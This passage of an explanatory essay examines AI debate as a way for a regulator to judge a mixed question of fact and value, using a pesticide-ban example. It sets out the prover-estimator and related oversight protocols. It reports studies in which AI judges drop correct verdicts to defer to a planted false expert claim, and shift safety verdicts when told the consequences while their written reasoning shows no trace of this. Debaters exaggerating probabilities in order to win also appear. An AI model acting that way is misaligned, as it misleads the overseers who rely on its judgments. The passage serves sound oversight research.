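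Models may also be biased before anyone gives them a side. *OptimismBench* (2026) reports that the probability judgments of 14 of 16 models leaned toward good outcomes, while those of two Anthropic models leaned toward bad ones. Optimism that affects both debaters equally will not change the side gap, but it could make one side look more accurate than the other. The researchers should therefore compare both debaters with the copy that had no side as well as with the truth.

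If the gap varies from one dispute to another with a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, 400 disputes would give a standard error of 1 point. The experiment could easily detect a gap of 7 points, like the one at the human tournaments. Asking about the same three disputes thousands of times would not be enough, because the result might depend on something peculiar to those disputes.

The researchers could test the effect of ambiguity by writing two versions of each file, one of which nearly settles the fact. They could test whether debaters argue better for what they believe by checking whether a model wins more often when its neutral probability favours its side. For this second test, they would need to ask for the judge's opinion before the debate and adjust for it, which would avoid the main weakness in Carro and colleagues' result.

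An experiment that only changed the prompt would be cheap. Prasad and Nguyen spent $13 on theirs, and So estimates that repeating the main profit experiment would cost about $123. Measuring the effect of training would cost more, because researchers would have to train a debater and repeat the questions at several points during training. A developer that already trains models to debate could save copies of the model at those points and question them without extra training.

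## Safeguards for AI debates that mix facts and values

Nobody has yet measured how much arguing for a side biases the probabilities a language model gives for factual claims. Developers can still design a debate so that any such bias would do little harm. Suppose a regulator is deciding whether to ban a pesticide that may harm wild bees, and has one copy of a model argue for the ban and another against it.

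### Separating the fact from the value

The debater for the ban might begin by saying that the pesticide poses an unacceptable risk to bees. That claim mixes a factual claim with a value judgment, so the regulator splits it. The factual part becomes a checkable prediction that, after three years of normal use, there will be at least 20 percent fewer wild bees near treated fields than near untreated ones. The value question is how much the country should pay to prevent such a loss.

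Suppose everyone accepts that a ban would cost farmers €30 million. As with the flood barrier, the threshold for a ban is that cost divided by the value of preventing the loss.

| Value of preventing the loss | Lowest probability that justifies a ban |
|---|---|
| €40 million | 0.75 |
| €50 million | 0.60 |
| €100 million | 0.30 |

The model puts the probability at 0.70 when it argues for the ban and at 0.50 when it argues against it. This difference affects the decision only if the judge values the bees at between about €43 million and €60 million. If the value is lower, the judge should reject the ban at either probability, and if it is higher, the judge should accept it. Here the judge settles on €50 million, so the two probabilities lead to opposite decisions.

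The whole procedure could run as follows. Nobody has tested it from start to finish.

| Step | Evidence from language models |
|---|---|
| 1. Copies with no side read the evidence and state a probability, without hearing about the ban | Related tests on AI judges |
| 2. The regulator assigns sides, and the same model prepares both cases and states a probability for each | Common in debate experiments, but not as a measure of bias in probabilities |
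| 3. The two copies debate, and the judge decides only the value question | Many tests of debate, none of this division |
| 4. An estimator with no side reads both cases, without the debaters' numbers, and gives the final probability | Related tests on reviewing and scoring; mathematical theory for one version |
| 5. The regulator compares that probability with the threshold | Proposal |

### Asking before anyone has a side

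In the mock trials, people who predicted the award before learning their role showed no bias. A regulator can easily get such predictions from an AI debater by starting a hundred new conversations, giving each one the file on bees, and asking for a probability before mentioning a debate. Suppose the answers average 0.52.

Nothing said in the debate can change that record. This matters because conversation can substantially shift a model's stated positions. Geng and colleagues found that GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 percent of cases when a model tried to persuade it by giving it relevant information.

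But an early answer misses whatever the debate reveals, such as the fact that the main field trial counted only honeybees. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked judges to choose between two answers before and after a debate. People chose correctly 41.3 percent of the time before the debate and 57.6 percent afterwards. Some of that gain may be noise, since random guessing after the debate would have raised their score to 50 percent. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from about 85 percent to 90 percent. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85 percent to 79 percent, though that could be chance. The regulator should therefore ask again after the debate, but keep the first answer and look for a reason behind any change.

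### Fresh copies that cannot see the numbers

Any repeat question should go to a new copy of the model rather than to the debaters, because their context still contains their own speeches. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) recommends reviewing a model's work in a new session instead of the one that produced it. Reviewing twice in the original session did not help. Of the problems the model reported, 21.0 percent were real, compared with 26.2 percent after a single review. That research was about finding mistakes, not estimating probabilities.

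A fresh copy can read both sides' arguments, but the regulator should first delete the 0.70 and the 0.50. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 texts from 0 to 5. Some prompts included an earlier score, drawn at random from below 4. Seven of the models gave lower scores on those prompts, by an average of 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1. Those prompts also described the text as a revision, so the earlier score may not explain the whole drop. In a follow-up test, neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the added information reduced the effect. Deleting the numbers is therefore safer than telling the copy to ignore them.

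### Hiding the decision

Even a copy that argues for neither side might distort its answer if it knows that a high probability will lead to a ban. To hide this link, the regulator can call the pesticide "compound 14", remove letters from ministries and farmers' groups, and give each copy only one question. A human panel would soon work out what the questions were for, because its members see all of them and talk to each other.

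The nearest test is *Context Over Content* (Gupta, Nair and colleagues, 2026), in which three models judged whether 1,520 responses were safe. Some prompts added a sentence about the consequences of the verdicts, for example that the evaluated model would be released to millions of users if it scored highly. With that sentence, a version of DeepSeek-R1 labelled 23.3 percent of one set of subtly harmful responses unsafe, down from 33.1 percent without it. This was the largest shift in many comparisons, and most were much smaller. A keyword search of the model's written reasoning found no mention of the consequences, so a regulator could not rely on reading it to detect this influence.

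A capable model may still guess that a question about insecticide and bees concerns a ban. As in the test for hidden caution, the regulator can keep the evidence the same and vary the consequences, telling half the copies of the model that a high probability would lead to a ban and the other half that it would lead only to planting more wildflowers.

### Reading the side gap

The side gap is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20. Two human experts might differ this much because they know different things, but here the same model read the same file for both sides. Random variation between runs could still produce a gap, so the regulator should repeat the question. If answers on each side have a standard deviation of 0.08, twenty runs per side give the gap a standard error of about 0.025.

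It is tempting to remove the bias by taking the midpoint, 0.60. As with two opposing experts, that works only if the two biases are equal and opposite. The gap shows how far apart the two answers are, but not how far each one has moved, so all of these are possible:

| Answer with no side | Effect of arguing for the ban | Effect of arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | +0.10 | −0.10 |
| 0.52 | +0.18 | −0.02 |
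| 0.68 | +0.02 | −0.18 |
| 0.45 | +0.25 | +0.05 |

The copies that answered before the debate gave a probability of 0.52, which points to the second row. One possible reason is that the model's safety training makes it argue weakly against the ban, since that side has to play down a chemical hazard. The midpoint just reaches the threshold for a ban, but if the true probability is 0.52, a ban costs €30 million to prevent an average loss of €26 million.

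Near 0 or 1, the midpoint of the two answers can be a poor estimate of the answer given without a side, even when the two biases are equally strong. Suppose that arguing for the ban multiplies the odds by some factor and arguing against it divides them by the same factor. If the two answers are 0.98 and 0.60, the answer given without a side would be about 0.90, but the midpoint is 0.79.

The gap is therefore more useful as a warning than as a correction. When the two numbers fall on opposite sides of the threshold, the regulator has a reason to pay for better evidence. But developers should not reward a model for having a small gap, because it could earn that reward by reporting a probability of 0.5 on both sides of every debate.

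### A separate estimator

American earthquake studies separate the proponents of a model from the evaluators who assess it. An AI debate can do the same by having the probabilities stated by a separate estimator whose reward does not depend on which side wins. The estimator could be a set of fresh copies of the debating model or a model trained only to forecast accurately.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, by Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), presents the best-developed theory of a debate with an estimator. They wanted to stop dishonest debaters from hiding a false step among claims that nobody can check. For example, a debater could claim that a very large number is prime, split the possible factors into ranges, and claim that no range contains one. A quick test can show that the number is not prime, but the opponent may have no practical way to find which range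 contains a factor.

The protocol works like this:

1. A prover answers the main question, and an estimator states the probability that the claim is true.
2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the claim into smaller ones.
3. The estimator states probabilities for the smaller claims.
4. The prover picks one of them, and the two models repeat the last two steps on it.
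5. When the claim is simple enough, a human judges it.

The prover earns a reward for predicting the direction of the estimator's errors. Suppose the estimator gives a claim a probability of 0.40, the prover says this is too low, and the estimator's answers about the smaller claims then imply 0.65. On average, the prover gains 0.25 times a weight that grows each round, and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the human's verdict replaces the estimator's new answers.

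The estimator has a stake because it loses whatever the prover gains. The prover also receives a small opening reward, which is larger on average when the estimator reports a higher probability that the prover's answer is right. The estimator can therefore gain by understating that probability at the start. Suppose the weights grow by a factor of four and there is one round of splitting. Understating the opening probability by 0.2 gains the estimator 0.2/16, or 0.0125, but an honest prover then wins back at least 0.2/4, or 0.05. The estimator therefore does better by being honest.

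Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that training the two models on these rewards should lead the prover to answer nearly all questions correctly, under several assumptions:

- **The argument is stable.** Small errors about the parts must not have a large effect on the conclusion. Suppose the prover claims that most of 60 field studies found a serious loss of bees. If 40 of them did, ten would have to be wrong to remove the majority, and a 1 percent chance of error in each study gives at most a 4 percent chance that the conclusion is wrong. If only 31 did, a single error is enough, and that chance can reach 31 percent.
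- **The prover knows the answers.** It must be able to answer nearly every smaller claim correctly.
- **The estimator can keep up.** It needs more computing effort than the prover, and the amount rises steeply with the number of parts in each split. Developers also have to train it to respond well to the prover's current strategy before they update the prover.
- **The human is right.** The proof treats the final human judgments as correct.

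A later version corrects an error in the main theorem that came from the definition of stability. The guarantee covers the average over many questions, so the prover can still be wrong about this pesticide.

The protocol rejects a claim, even a true one, if the prover cannot find a stable argument for it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard this as erring on the side of safety, which makes sense when an AI system is defending its own work but is less reassuring when the claim is that a pesticide kills bees. The theory also covers only claims that are definitely true or false and that human judgments can settle. It may therefore apply to "most of the valid studies found a serious loss" but not to the forecast that "bees will be scarcer in three years."

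A newer protocol doesn't use the estimator's probabilities. In *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), the second debater either shows that an argument depends too heavily on small errors or picks one part of it to check. If the prover falsely claims that 40 of the 60 studies support it, at least ten of those 40 must be misreported, so checking one at random exposes the lie at least a quarter of the time. Sixteen independent checks would expose it about 99 percent of the time. The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, but the regulator would get a verdict on the literature instead of a probability. Both protocols are still mathematical proposals and have not been tested on language models.

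A simpler way to remove the stake is to let models change sides. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two models with different answers look for the exact point on which they disagreed, and let each adopt the other's answer. A weaker judge then chose correctly 62.1 percent of the time, compared with 49.2 percent after a standard debate. The method assumes the models cooperate honestly, and they can also agree on a wrong answer. The regulator could use it for the factual question about bees and keep opposing sides for the argument about value.

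### Rewarding accuracy

The regulator may still want probabilities from the debaters, because they have studied the evidence most closely. Any reward for accuracy then has to offset the incentive to exaggerate in order to win. Suppose a win is worth 1, and raising the stated probability by 0.10 raises the chance of winning by 0.05. With a quadratic penalty of weight k, the debater's best exaggeration is 0.25/k, by the same formula as for an engineer whose bonus grows with the report. If the penalty has the same weight as a win (k = 1), the best exaggeration is 0.25. Reducing it to 0.02 would require k = 12.5.

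At that weight, accuracy would dominate the training. A debater that honestly said 0.90 would lose about as much if the event did not happen as it could earn from ten wins. A compensation rule like Boutilier's could cancel the reward for winning, but then the model would have no reason to argue well. Hiding the debaters' probabilities from the judge has smaller drawbacks. Since a hidden probability cannot help a debater win, even a small reward for accuracy gives it a reason to be honest. No published experiment seems to have trained debaters this way.

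A ban would also leave the outcome unknown. Developers could pay for controlled field trials on a random 5 percent of the statements in their training debates and multiply the penalties for those statements by 20. The average incentive would be the same as if they tested every statement at the normal penalty, as long as the debaters could not tell which statements they would test.

The regulator can check a debater's probabilities for consistency without knowing the outcome, by asking in separate conversations how likely the loss is to happen and how likely it is not to happen. If the answers are 0.70 and 0.45, they add up to 1.15, so at least one is wrong. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested a yes-or-no version on 15 models. If two models both accept a claim and its opposite, they must share an error, even if nobody knows which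 claim is true. After allowing for the models' general tendency to say yes, this check caught between 30 and 78 percent of the false claims that both models had accepted. It missed every case in which both accepted the false claim and rejected the true one. The regulator's check would likewise miss a biased debater that answers 0.70 and 0.30, because those answers add up to 1.

### Shared errors

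If a hundred copies of a model all give a probability of 0.52, they may still be wrong in the same direction because they have the same training, and the side gap cannot reveal that error.

Using another company's model as the estimator may not help much. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 forecasting questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. This figure exaggerates their common bias because each error is the forecast minus the outcome, and all three models face the same outcome. Even models that correctly gave every coin toss a probability of 0.5 would have perfectly correlated errors. All three models also overestimated the chance of a "yes", by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, which is more worrying.

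Gorbett and colleagues also compared pairs of models from the same family with pairs from different families. With one method of reading the models' internal activations, both models accepted 9.8 percent of false claims in same-family pairs and 8.9 percent in mixed pairs. With another method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, so using a different model may help even less as models improve.

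To find an error that all the models share, the regulator needs evidence from outside them, such as how often comparable pesticides have caused a loss this large.

### A judge who believes the argument

A judge may accept a debater's claim even after checking evidence that contradicts it. Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded but Not Immune*, gave four AI judges tools to check whether another AI system had completed a task, such as moving 200 rows of data. The researchers then added one false sentence saying that a domain expert had reviewed the work and reached the opposite conclusion. This overturned up to 40 percent of the verdicts that had been correct, depending on the judge and the type of task.

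In 67 to 75 percent of the cases where a Claude judge changed a correct verdict to a wrong one, it had investigated, reached the right conclusion, and then deferred to the expert. Confident claims swayed judges more than hedged ones, and claims from a domain expert swayed them more than claims from another AI judge. A debater that wins by saying "toxicologists have confirmed a serious loss" could learn to say so in every debate.

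Instructing the judge not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts that were overturned from 18 to 5 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.6. But it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that were corrected by the expert's note, from 30 to 12 percent. Brown and colleagues wrote the instruction knowing what kind of false claim to expect, so it might work less well against a debater that tries something new. Their test also had no opposing debater, who could have asked which toxicologists had confirmed the loss.

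The safest response is to keep the judge from setting the probability. A moving speech about bees can then legitimately change how much the judge values them, but it cannot raise the probability from 0.52 to 0.70. The debaters can still bias the estimator, because it also reads their cases. The regulator can reduce that risk by removing any appeal to an authority that the evidence file does not support.

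### Facts that contain values

Rewriting "unacceptable risk" as "at least 20 percent scarcer" still leaves value judgments in the choice of 20 percent, three years and wild bees. A debater for the ban would prefer a threshold of 5 percent, because a loss of at least 5 percent is more likely, and could then describe that loss to the judge as if it were a disaster.

The regulator can ask the estimator for the probabilities of losses of at least 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent, and ask the judge to value each size of loss separately, so that neither side gains by choosing the threshold. The comparison with untreated fields is harder to fix. If farmers would replace the banned pesticide with another one, it is more useful to ask how many more bees would survive under the replacement. Both debaters should be able to propose such questions before anyone estimates the answers.

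Some claims cannot be fully separated into facts and values. Whether the manufacturer deserves another chance after hiding an unfavourable trial depends on what it knew and how blameworthy that makes it. The estimator can give a probability that its managers had read the results, but the judge has to decide how much to blame the manufacturer and whether it deserves another chance.
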